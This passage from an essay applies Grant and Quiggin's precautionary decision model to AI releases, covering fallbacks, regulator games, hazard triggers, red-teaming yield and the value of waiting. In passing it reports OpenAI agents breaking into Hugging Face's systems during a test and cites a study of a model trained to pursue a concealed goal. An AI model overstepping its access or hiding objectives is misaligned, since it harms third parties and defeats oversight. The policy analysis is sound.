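In *A preference model for choice subject to surprise* (2014), Grant and Quiggin describe preferences that lead to this two-step procedure. They assume that a person can put precise probabilities on ordinary events but knows only that the chance of a surprise is somewhere from 0 to 100 percent. She sorts her options into three groups, ranking those open to an unforeseen bad outcome lowest, those with no unforeseen outcomes in the middle, and those open only to an unforeseen good outcome highest. To compare two options in the same group, she replaces any unforeseen outcome with the worst or best outcome on her list.

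This ranking places any option in the lowest group below the certainty of the worst outcome on the list. A company with these preferences would rather be certain to suffer the worst loss it can foresee than accept a tiny chance of an unforeseen disaster in return for a large benefit. Few people would want that as a general policy. Steele and Stefánsson's catch-all avoids this result, but only if the company invents a probability and a utility for "something else".

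Grant and Quiggin reply that nobody can find the best balance between the risk of surprise and the effort of looking for more possibilities, because choosing that balance is also a decision that might leave something out, as is any decision about how to choose it. The only way to learn whether a possibility is worth considering is to consider it. Any procedure that people can follow will therefore look imperfect to someone who knows more.

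Grant and Quiggin judge procedures by a standard from the psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer, who call a rule of thumb ecologically rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. For example, someone who has to say which of two cities is larger can pick the one she has heard of. This works because people tend to hear more about large cities. In Grant and Quiggin's version, a rule is ecologically rational compared with another if its true average payoff is at least as high. The company can check this only after the decision, once it knows which hazards it missed, because the check requires both columns of the table.

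### Holding back or studying first

Grant and Quiggin's rules depend on a secure option, a course of action whose outcome no unlisted event can make worse. In the example, the secure option is to hold the model back without a study. A secure option can still be risky, as long as all its risks are listed. For example, a company that has sold the same simple spam filter for ten years may know from experience that one customer in a hundred will lose an important email, and have no reason to expect anything else to go wrong.

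The strong form of their principle applies whenever a secure option exists and requires the decision-maker to "exclude any strategy that is subject to unfavorable surprises". A strategy is subject to such surprises if induction supports the belief that some unconsidered event would make it worse than the secure option. This rules out releasing the model without a study. It also rules out the study, because if the study finds a new hazard, the company withdraws and ends up at −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by holding back. Holding back is the only option left, and its payoff of 0 is better than −3.4 but well below 4.6. Grant and Quiggin consider it "somewhat perverse" for a principle of caution to prevent people from learning more.

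Their first proposition is that, if a secure option is worth 0 and induction supports the existence of bad surprises, the strong form is worth following ("ecologically rational") if and only if the naive policy's true average payoff is below 0. This follows from the definitions, since the strong form always yields 0. It means a company can be right to expect bad surprises and still be wrong to hold back. In the example, the naive policy's average payoff is below 0 only if the chance of the unlisted hazard is above about 21 percent.

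The modified form allows a strategy open to bad surprises if the decision-maker can add a fallback option, which is a way of withdrawing that limits the loss. Let V be the expected payoff of the project on the existing list, cₙ the cost of keeping the fallback available if there is no surprise, and cₛ an upper limit on the expected loss if there is one. A fallback has to satisfy

V − cₙ > cₛ

In words, the project must still gain more if there is no surprise than it can lose if there is one. In the example, V is 8 and both costs are 1, which is the cost of the study. The gain without a surprise is 8 − 1 = 7, which is greater than the possible loss of 1. Studying first and withdrawing if the news is bad therefore meets the condition, and it earns the company 4.6 on average.

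The second proposition compares the two forms. If a fallback exists and a bad surprise is less likely than not, the modified form does better than the strong form. The proof is short. If the probability of a surprise is π, the modified form yields at least

(1 − π) × (V − cₙ) − π × cₛ

When π is below 50 percent, the gain is larger and more probable than the loss, so the total is positive, compared with 0 under the strong form.

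The 50 percent threshold is sufficient but not necessary, and the company can often tolerate a much higher chance of a surprise. In the example, the formula gives 7 − 8π, which is positive for any π below 87.5 percent. The general limit is (V − cₙ) / (V − cₙ + cₛ), which is always above one half because of how Grant and Quiggin define a fallback. If the study cost 3 instead of 1, the limit would fall to 62.5 percent.

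| Chance of the unlisted hazard | Release without a study | Hold back | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.2 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 30% | −3.4 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 60% | −14.8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | −26.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Studying first is the best of the three policies when the chance of the unlisted hazard is between about 3 and 87.5 percent. The company can't measure that chance, but it needs only enough experience to think that such hazards are neither extremely rare nor almost universal. The strong form is better when the company understands its product so poorly that nearly every study would end in a withdrawal.

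### Making the developer prove its case

In the example so far, one company receives all the benefits and suffers all the damage. Grant and Quiggin also describe a game with a developer and a regulator. The developer decides whether to pay for the study, and the regulator then approves or refuses the release. If the regulator approves, the developer keeps the benefit of 10 and the public suffers any damage. The regulator wants the best total for everyone, including the developer. The next table uses the same numbers and assumes that the regulator refuses the release if a study finds the unlisted hazard.

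| | The regulator approves if there is no study | The regulator refuses if there is no study |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skips the study | Developer 10, everyone together −3.4 | Developer 0, everyone together 0 |
| The developer pays for the study | Developer 6, everyone together 4.6 | Developer 6, everyone together 4.6 |

If the regulator approves by default, the developer earns 10 without a study and only 6 with one, so it skips the study. Telling the developer that its list may be missing hazards doesn't change this, because the study costs money and can only affect the decision by giving the regulator a reason to refuse. A developer that suspects a hidden hazard has, if anything, more reason not to look for it.

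If the regulator refuses by default, the developer gets 0 without the study and 6 with it, so it pays for the study. Even a developer that is sure its model is safe will pay if it predicts the refusal, because it expects the study to confirm that the model is safe. A developer that doesn't predict the refusal will skip the study and be turned down.

The exception is a developer that follows the strong form itself. It will refuse to risk the cost of the study, so the regulator will refuse the release. But a developer usually has more reason than the public to take this risk, because it doesn't pay for the fraud. In the example, the developer gains from the study on average if the chance of the unlisted hazard is below 90 percent. For a company that suffers all the damage, the chance must be below 87.5 percent.

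The game makes precise the Wingspread statement's requirement that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. In Grant and Quiggin's game, the developer has to give the regulator enough information to show that somebody has looked for bad surprises, or that the losses from them would be small. The developer doesn't have to prove the activity harmless, which no developer could do. Once the regulator has this information, it can go back to deciding by ordinary expected utility.

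### When surprises can be good

The model leaves out unexpected benefits, and AI may bring many of them. A new AI system could turn out to help design vaccines even if nobody trained it for that. A rule that counts unlisted hazards but not unlisted benefits would then be biased against release, just as the naive policy is biased toward it.

Grant and Quiggin accept that some activities, such as scientific research, should attract people because they may lead to discoveries nobody expected. They propose a matching rule for a funder choosing between a well-understood development project and several research projects that look worse on paper. The funder sets a limit on the expected loss it will accept. If the best research project is within that limit, the funder chooses it, even though the development project has a higher expected payoff from foreseen outcomes. The rule benefits the funder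 if the unforeseen discoveries are worth more than the limit on average, and if projects that look better on paper also tend to lead to better discoveries.

An AI release is open to both good and bad surprises. Grant and Quiggin put such options in the lowest group, together with those open only to bad surprises. They assume this ranking rather than derive it from anything more basic. They show that their preferences lead to a precautionary principle, but restrict the result to a "domain of unfavorable surprises", in which a surprise never improves the outcome. Critics could reasonably say that AI is outside this domain.

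The best defense of treating good and bad surprises differently is that a delay usually only postpones the benefits of a good one. In *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle* (2013), Quiggin imagines that the climate turns out to be much less sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists believe. Governments would then have spent too much on clean energy, but they could still use the coal and oil left in the ground. Similarly, a company that studies a model for three months and finds an unexpected medical use can still release it. After a catastrophe, the company may have no way to undo the damage. The defense is weaker if people will die during those three months for lack of the treatment.

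Unforeseen benefits also weaken the case for holding back much more than the case for studying first. Suppose every release in the example brings unforeseen benefits with an average value of g. Releasing without a study is now worth −3.4 + g, and studying first is worth 4.6 + 0.7g, because the company still releases the ordinary 70 percent. Releasing without a study is better than always holding back once g is above 3.4, but it's better than studying first only if g is above about 26.7, more than two and a half times the benefit the company knew about. A company that expects large unforeseen benefits from its models therefore has a good argument against the strong form, but a weak one against a cheap study.

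### Studies that miss the hazard

Grant and Quiggin assume that the study always finds the unlisted hazard if it exists. No AI test is nearly that reliable. Test designers have to decide what to look for, and a test of whether a model helps with fraud won't reveal a hazard unrelated to fraud.

Suppose the study finds the unlisted hazard with probability s. When it misses, the company releases the model and gets −30 − 1 = −31 on average. The value of studying first becomes

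0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × [s × (−1) + (1 − s) × (−31)] = 9s − 4.4

This is positive only if s, the chance that the study detects the hazard, is above about 49 percent. Below that, the modified form is worse than holding back. Below about 11 percent, doing the study is also worse than releasing the model without one.

The problem gets worse when the developer chooses its own study. In the game with the regulator, the developer earns 9 − 3s on average, so it does best with a study that never finds anything, as long as the regulator accepts the result. The public needs s to be as high as possible. Refusing by default makes the developer pay for a study, but not necessarily a good one. The regulator would have to choose the test or the tester and estimate how often the test finds hazards that its designers didn't expect.

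The best reply on behalf of the modified form is that a pilot project can also serve as a fallback, and Quiggin mentions pilots as well as detailed evaluations. Suppose a company releases the model to a small group first and can withdraw it soon enough to limit the unlisted damage to 40. Even if the study misses the hazard and the company loses the whole benefit of the model by withdrawing it, the release is still worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 4 on average. The study no longer has to find every hazard, because the company can still stop after the small release. This works only if the harm becomes visible while the release is still small. Both the study and the pilot would miss a hazard that takes years to appear, or that appears only when millions of people use the model.

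### Tests that cause harm

For Grant and Quiggin, the worst result of a study is losing the money spent on it. But testing an AI system means running it, often with tools and realistic targets, and AI testing led to several real incidents in 2026. If the unlisted hazard can do damage during the study, the company can't assume it will lose only 1.

In the example, let x be the chance that testing a model with the unlisted hazard causes the full damage of 400. Studying first is then worth 4.6 − 120x, which is still positive if x is below about 3.8 percent. Grant and Quiggin's definition of a fallback is stricter. It requires the expected loss after a surprise, 1 + 400x, to be less than 7, so x must be below 1.5 percent. The company has no good way to estimate x, because nobody has described the hazard.

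One answer is to apply the modified form to the study itself. The company can ask whether the test is open to bad surprises and, if it is, what would limit the loss. It might begin with work that doesn't require running the model, such as reviewing the training data, and then test the model on an isolated computer before giving it access to anything outside. Each stage is a fallback for the next. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the company could also be wrong about the isolation. If the company can't find any test that it could stop in time, the definition isn't satisfied, and the modified form, like the strong form, requires holding the model back without testing it further.

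### Holding back while rivals continue

Both forms of the principle apply only if there is a secure option. In the example, holding back is secure because a model that nobody uses can't cause any surprises. It is no longer secure if a rival is about to release a similar model, because the public will be exposed to the same unlisted hazards whatever the company does. Grant and Quiggin say that without a secure option, there may well be no decision consistent with the principle, which is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint that strong precaution is paralysing.

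In the simplest case, the rival releases its model without a study whatever the company does, and the harms from the two models add up. The rival's release is worth −3.4 to everyone together, so the total is −6.8 if the company also releases without a study, −3.4 if it holds back and 1.2 if it studies first. The rival's release lowers every total by the same amount, so the order of the options doesn't change. Holding back is no longer fully secure, but it still guarantees that the company won't make things worse. The study may even become more valuable. If the company publishes a warning and the rival acts on it, the rival's release is worth 5.6 instead of −3.4, and the total rises from 1.2 to 10.2.

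This reply fails if the company's decision changes what the rival does. For example, holding back might let a careless competitor take over the market, with consequences nobody has thought through. The company would then be exposed to surprises whether or not it released the model.

Quiggin deals with a similar problem in climate policy, where the "status quo" isn't a secure option, whether it means current policies or today's climate. Under current policies, emissions keep growing, and nobody knows exactly how the climate will respond. Today's climate can't be kept, since temperatures are still adjusting to past emissions. He concludes that the secure option is the one free of surprises, "if it exists", even if it requires a great deal of change. For the climate, he thinks the nearest thing is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a low level. He estimates that cutting emissions by 90 percent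 over 40 years would cost roughly 3 percent of national income, and argues that even large errors in his assumptions wouldn't change that figure very much.

The equivalent for AI would probably be a delay or a testing requirement that applied to every developer. This would remove the problem of the careless rival, so a regulator may have a secure option where a single company has none. But we understand the drawbacks of restricting AI less well than Quiggin thinks we understand the costs of clean energy. A delay could postpone benefits nobody has identified, and it could push some developers to work in secret or move abroad. A regulator would therefore also need to check a delay for unforeseen effects before calling it secure.

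Quiggin's other test is how much room a choice leaves for a fallback. If governments aim for a greenhouse gas concentration of 450 parts per million and then discover that the climate is more fragile than they thought, he believes emergency measures could bring the effective level down to about 350, though he warns that they would be expensive and might have side effects. With a higher target, the same measures might not be enough. A company without a secure option can also use this test by preferring a release it can withdraw to one it can't, such as publishing the files people need to run their own copy of the model.

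## Choosing signs that unidentified hazards are likely

Grant and Quiggin recommend that a company take precautions when similar decisions have brought bad surprises before. Writing this into a policy or law requires an observable sign that the company's list of hazards is probably incomplete.

Any such sign will produce false alarms and misses, as tests for identified hazards do. Unlike with those tests, nobody can estimate d′ for the signs, even roughly, because nobody knows which of today's models have unidentified hazards. A regulator therefore has to choose among the signs mostly by working out how each could raise a false alarm or miss a hazard.

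### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, a common approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception.

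Models trained with more compute have usually been able to do more things, including things their developers didn't plan for, so a list of hazards written for smaller models is more likely to have gaps for larger ones. Before training starts, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use, so this sign is available earlier than any other discussed here.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute measures what goes into a model, and the same amount produces more ability every year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations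 may therefore have abilities that nobody had seen in a model of any size when legislators chose that threshold.

More and more ordinary models exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April the Commission hadn't committed to one.

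Raising a fixed compute threshold would reduce false alarms but cause more misses. For unidentified hazards, a relative threshold would probably work better. For example, the trigger could fire when a model uses three times as much compute as any model that has been in wide use for a year. It would then flag models of an unfamiliar size without flagging every new model of a familiar size. It would still miss a small model that a new training method had made much more capable.

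### A jump in general capability

A capability index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, and METR used it for the comparison above. An index measures capability, while compute only predicts it, so an index also reflects improvements that come from better methods. A large jump in the index suggests that the company's experience with earlier models is a poor guide to the new one.

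A rule that compares each model with the one before it is easy to avoid, even by accident. Suppose the trigger fires when a new model scores at least 10 points more than its predecessor. A company that releases five models, each 4 points better than the last, gains 20 points without setting it off. Measuring from the last model that outsiders searched thoroughly for new hazards would be better. If that was the model just before these five, the third release would score 12 points above it and fire the trigger.

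The rule also has to cover unreleased models. METR found that such models were behind most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. They rule out the view that progress was steady apart from one step, which someone looking only at public models could defend, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company that used its best models only in-house could be exposed to new hazards for months before an index of public models moved.

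Finally, a single average score can hide uneven abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involve launching one and 25 percent of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. A model could improve enormously at one dangerous task while its average score barely changed. Checking individual scores for jumps helps, but only for abilities that some benchmark measures.

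### Results beyond the end of the test

METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Human experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they need serves as the measure of difficulty. METR then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

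Here, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of t at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

METR can estimate h only if the agent fails at enough of the long tasks. If it succeeds at nearly all of them, a horizon of 50 hours fits the results about as well as one of 500. Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. On May 8, 2026, METR added the stronger Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

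A result like this could itself be a trigger. Once a model exceeds the range a test can measure, its developer can't use the score to show that the model lacks an ability. The developer's list of hazards may also omit some that no earlier model was capable enough to cause. This trigger wouldn't stop every model, as a demand for proof of harmlessness would.

However, whether a model exceeds what a test can measure depends on the test as well as the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's newest update, published on November 20. It adds much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, measured with them, the leading models can finish work that takes a person about a week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If a law had restricted any model that METR's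 tasks couldn't measure, the longer tasks might have ended the restriction even though nobody had looked for new hazards, so such a law would have to name a particular version of the test.

The longer scale is also less exact. Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37. The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the scale. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less.

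Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a trigger for "any tenfold rise" would treat both increases the same way.

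The more serious problem is that METR's tasks cover only self-contained work that a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this selects for tidy work and exaggerates what AI can do in practice. According to Faisal, Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the horizon for real tasks. His estimates, at an 80 percent success rate, are about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly 5 and 11 hours. If Naam is right, a model could pass the ceiling while still needing a lot of help with ordinary work, and the trigger would be a false alarm. The trigger could also completely miss a hazard that requires no skill at long programming tasks, such as a chatbot that gradually isolates lonely users from their friends.

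### What open-ended red-teaming finds

In open-ended red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave without a fixed list of failures to look for. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the largest models should likewise search beyond a standard list. The yield of this testing is the number of new types of failure found for a given amount of effort, such as 100 hours. Testers who found six new types in the last 100 hours will probably find more in the next 100. If testers have found none in the last 500 hours, either few are left or these testers can't find them.

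Finding few hazards is weak evidence that few exist unless someone has measured how good the testers are. One way to measure this is to plant a hazard and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to look for anything concerning, without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

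This experiment estimates s, the chance that a study detects an unlisted hazard. In the earlier example, studying first was better than holding back only if s was above about 49 percent. The result of three successes out of four looks encouraging but is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 percent. The teams also knew there was something to find, and a planted hazard is one that somebody has already thought of.

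Comparing the failures found by independent teams gives an estimate of how many remain unidentified. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 types of failure, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's types, so it may have found half of all types, which would put the total at 30. The two lists together contain 25, leaving about 5 that neither team found. This is usually an underestimate, because some failures are easy for everyone to find, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and both teams may miss the same types.

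Developers increasingly use AI to search for hazards. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. A company can run far more conversations this way than it could with human testers. But people write the instructions for the conversations and choose the behaviors to score, so their ideas of what might go wrong can still limit the search.

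AI models are still weak at designing tests for something new, which takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The best recent models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. For now, an automated search that finds little is therefore less reassuring than one would expect from the number of conversations.

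As with any study of a developer's own model, someone else should choose the testers, because the developer could reduce how much they find by hiring inexperienced ones or giving them little time. Compute and red-teaming work fairly well together as signs. An unusually large training run could trigger a required outside search for hazards, and whether restrictions follow could then depend on how much the search finds.

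### Incidents of a new type

A regulator can count past failures instead of searching for new ones. Suppose it has 400 reports of incidents involving AI models and has sorted them by type. Most types appear many times, but 12 appear only once. How likely is the next incident to be of a type that isn't in the records?

I. J. Good published an answer in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German ciphers during the war. Let n be the number of reports and n₁ the number of types that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

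P(next incident is of an unseen type) ≈ n₁ / n

which here is 12 / 400, or 3 percent.

The types already seen contain information about those that nobody has seen. If we remove one of the 400 reports at random, the chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 399 is 12 in 400, because 12 of the reports are the only ones of their type. The next report should be about as likely to be of a new type.

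If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types that appear exactly once in n reports is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the probability that type i doesn't occur in the first n − 1 reports and then occurs in the nth. This result doesn't require knowing how many types exist or what they are.

The result does depend on how finely the regulator sorts the reports.

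| How the regulator sorts the 400 reports | Types that appear once | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly ("cyberattack") | 4 | 1% |
| More narrowly ("theft of passwords") | 12 | 3% |
| Very narrowly ("theft of passwords through a calendar app") | 60 | 15% |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Whether this was the first incident of its type or one more cyberattack depends on how narrowly the categories are defined. The regulator should therefore fix the categories before counting, and the best guide is probably whether an incident would require a new safeguard.

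### How much 400 reports can establish

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2013), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, give a confidence bound that holds however many types there are and however common each one is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of an unseen type is no higher than

n₁/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

and the lower limit is the same distance below n₁/n, less a further 1/n. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. At 400 reports the added term is 2.41 × √(4.38/400), or about 25 percentage points. The regulator can therefore be confident only that the chance is somewhere between 0 and 28 percent. It would need about 10,000 reports to reduce the margin to 5 points.

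That guarantee covers the worst possible case, and a large-sample approximation by the statistician Warren Esty (1983) is much narrower. It also uses n₂, the number of types that appear exactly twice. The standard error is

√(n₁ × (1 − n₁/n) + 2n₂) / n

If n₂ is 6, this is about 1.2 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 percent. A trigger set at 10 percent would fire if applied to the upper end of the guaranteed range, but not to that of the approximate one. A regulator has to decide in advance which range to use, just as the company had to decide how to form its range for p. The approximation is reasonable if the reports are independent, but incidents often aren't. After one person publishes a way around a model's safeguards, many others copy it. The copies add to n without adding new types, so the estimate falls.

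### Software testing, and why new models are different

Software testers face a related problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds random inputs to other software to make it crash. If a million inputs have caused no crash, they must decide whether to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery*, treats each distinct behavior of the software as a species and each input as a sighting. If 20 behaviors have occurred exactly once in the million inputs, the chance that the next input produces a new behavior is about 20 in a million. A first crash would be a new behavior, so the chance of a crash is at most about the same, and the testers can stop when this figure is low enough.

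The method works because the fuzzer draws every input from the same source and the program doesn't change. Many modern fuzzers break the first condition by favoring inputs similar to those that recently produced something new. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

AI incidents violate both conditions. Attackers learn from each other, and each new model changes what can go wrong. Suppose the 400 reports came from models that could only chat, and a company now releases one that can also operate a computer. The new model soon accounts for a fifth of all incidents, and 30 percent of those are of types that nobody has seen. The chance that the next incident is of an unseen type is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 30%, or 8.4 percent, but an estimate from the old records would still be 3 percent. Some of the new types had a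 probability of zero before the release, so more data about the old models could not have revealed them.

The regulator could start a separate count for each model, but it would have very few reports when it most needed the answer. At 25 reports, the margin in the guaranteed bound is about 100 percentage points, so the bound excludes nothing. The estimate is most useful for a model that has been in use for some time and changes little, because it can show whether surprises are becoming rarer. For a new kind of model, a low figure from old incidents isn't evidence of safety, but a high figure is still a warning, because it shows that the list was incomplete even for familiar models.

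### Does this give the catch-all a probability?

The Good-Turing estimate partly answers critics who say there is no basis for assigning a probability to the catch-all, the table's column for "something else". It uses a record of past surprises to estimate the probability of another, without requiring anyone to describe it.

The company needs to know the chance that its release will lead to at least one incident of a new type, whereas 3 percent is the chance that any single incident is of a new type. If it expects 40 incidents from the model and the old pattern continues, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 percent. Most new types may be trivial, such as an unusual way of getting a chatbot to swear. If one new type in ten is serious, the chance of at least one serious incident of a new type is about 11 percent.

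The company can put that figure into the catch-all column of the earlier release decision, where releasing the model scored 8.99 before anyone allowed for unlisted hazards. It should then hold the model back if the release would be worth less than about −70 when a serious surprise occurs. The estimate can't show whether the release would be worth that little, because it measures only how often new types appear, and a type that delays a company by an afternoon counts the same as one that causes a catastrophe.

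Past losses from new types of incident do not reliably fill the gap, because rare disasters can dominate the expected loss and still be absent from the records. Suppose 199 of every 200 new types cause 1 unit of damage and the other causes 10,000. The true average is about 51. A regulator with 12 examples has a 94 percent chance of seeing none of the catastrophic type, and would then estimate the average at 1. The critics are therefore right about the catch-all's utility, even if they are too pessimistic about its probability.

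A rough probability can be enough to justify further study. With the numbers used earlier for Grant and Quiggin's game, studying first was the best policy if the chance of a serious unlisted hazard was between about 3 and 87.5 percent. If the release has a 70 percent chance of at least one new type of incident, the chance of a serious one falls within that range whether one in 40 new types is serious or all of them are. The company would need far better information to justify releasing the model without a study.

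## Choosing the measure and the conditions for lifting it

Once a trigger is met, someone has to know which measure to take and when to lift it. The right measure depends partly on whether anyone has identified the hazard, because designing a filter, for example, requires knowing what to block.

### From monitoring to a ban

| Measure | What happens | What it can protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company releases the model and watches how people use it | Hazards that become visible while the company can still respond |
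| Targeted safeguard | The company blocks one kind of help, such as advice on growing pathogens | The hazard its designers had in mind |
| Restricted access | Only vetted customers can use the model | Misuse by strangers, and part of any other hazard |
| Staged release | The company adds users in steps and stops if something goes wrong | Hazards that appear early and on a small scale |
| Regulatory sandbox | A few users try the model under a regulator's supervision | The same hazards as a staged release, with an outside observer |
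| Pause | The company stops training, testing or offering the model for a while, as OpenAI did with some training in 2026 | Every hazard of the activity, until the pause ends |
| Ban | The activity stops for good | Every hazard of the activity |

In *The PP and innovation*, the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns against treating precaution as a choice between allowing a technology and banning it. Its example is a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to approve the first steam engines. The regulator might refuse because of global warming, and so prevent the rise in living standards that industrialisation brought. Nobody alive at the time could have predicted either result. The regulator could instead approve the engines and review their effects periodically, or begin with small pilots.

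A targeted safeguard is often the least disruptive measure against an identified hazard, because it leaves the model's other uses alone. Against an unidentified hazard, a company needs to limit how many people use the model and which systems it can reach. It also needs to keep a fallback so that it can withdraw the model if a surprise occurs. Monitoring does little good if the company can't stop the damage it detects. Since most releases involve both kinds of uncertainty, a company might filter questions about pathogens and also add users slowly in case something else is wrong.

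Some writers want a stricter approach to harms from which nobody could recover. According to the OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach*, Nassim Taleb and his colleagues think the only strategy that matters in such cases is to change the available options until none can end in ruin. For example, a company could deny an unfamiliar model access to a power grid's controls without estimating how likely it is to cause a blackout.

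### Regulating uses instead of models

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that regulators developed their precautionary frameworks for older AI systems, which analyse large data sets, and that these frameworks poorly suit models like ChatGPT. It recommends regulating specific applications case by case instead of writing general rules.

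Regulating specific uses of a model has clear advantages for identified hazards. A medical regulator can describe how a wrong diagnosis harms a patient and test for it. A restriction on medical advice also doesn't affect someone who uses the same model to write poetry.

The approach works less well for unidentified hazards, because no regulator is responsible for a use that nobody has thought of. Some hazards also appear before a model has any customers. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule about medical or financial applications wouldn't have applied. AEI itself describes how companies in the United States must test a new drug extensively before it goes on sale, and how surveillance continues afterwards because nobody can anticipate all the drug's effects. A similar system for AI would combine rules for particular uses with general limits on how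 fast an unfamiliar model spreads.

### What waiting is worth

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run a copy of the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights it has published.

Suppose publishing the weights gains 10 if the model is harmless, which has a probability of 0.9, and loses 60 if it is harmful. Publishing now is worth

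0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

which is better than never publishing. The company could also wait a year, at a cost of 2. If it learns the truth during that year, it publishes only a harmless model, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If it learns nothing, it publishes anyway and ends up with 3 − 2 = 1. With a probability L of learning the truth, waiting is worth

7L + 1 × (1 − L) = 1 + 6L

This is more than 3 only if L is above one third.

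*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this way of valuing a delay for decisions about developing wild land. Economists call the result quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate choice. In the example, it is 7 − 3 = 4 if the company is sure to learn the truth.

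The OECD illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. After a period of waiting, an unusually valuable forest is worth 320 in total if the owner preserves it and 140 if she clears it. An ordinary forest is worth 60 preserved and 140 cleared. An owner who waits learns which kind she has before choosing, so she can preserve a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one. A cost-benefit analysis that compares only clearing now with preserving forever omits the option to wait, which makes clearing now look better than it is.

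A delay gains nothing if nobody can learn from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because an unused model reveals little about what millions of people would do with it. The company may learn more by running the model on its own computers for a year and letting customers use it there.

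Suppose hosting the model this way causes a loss of 1 instead of 2, because customers get some of the benefits, and a harmful model does damage of 6 during the year.

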